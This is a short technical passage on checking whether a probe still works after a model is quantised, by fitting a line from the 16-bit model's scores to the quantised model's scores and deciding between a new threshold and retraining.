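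Varshney also recommends fitting a straight line that predicts the quantised model's scores from the 16-bit ones. A slope near 1 with a constant offset means a new threshold is enough. If the slope is well below 1 or the points scatter widely, the signal has changed, and the researcher should train a new probe.
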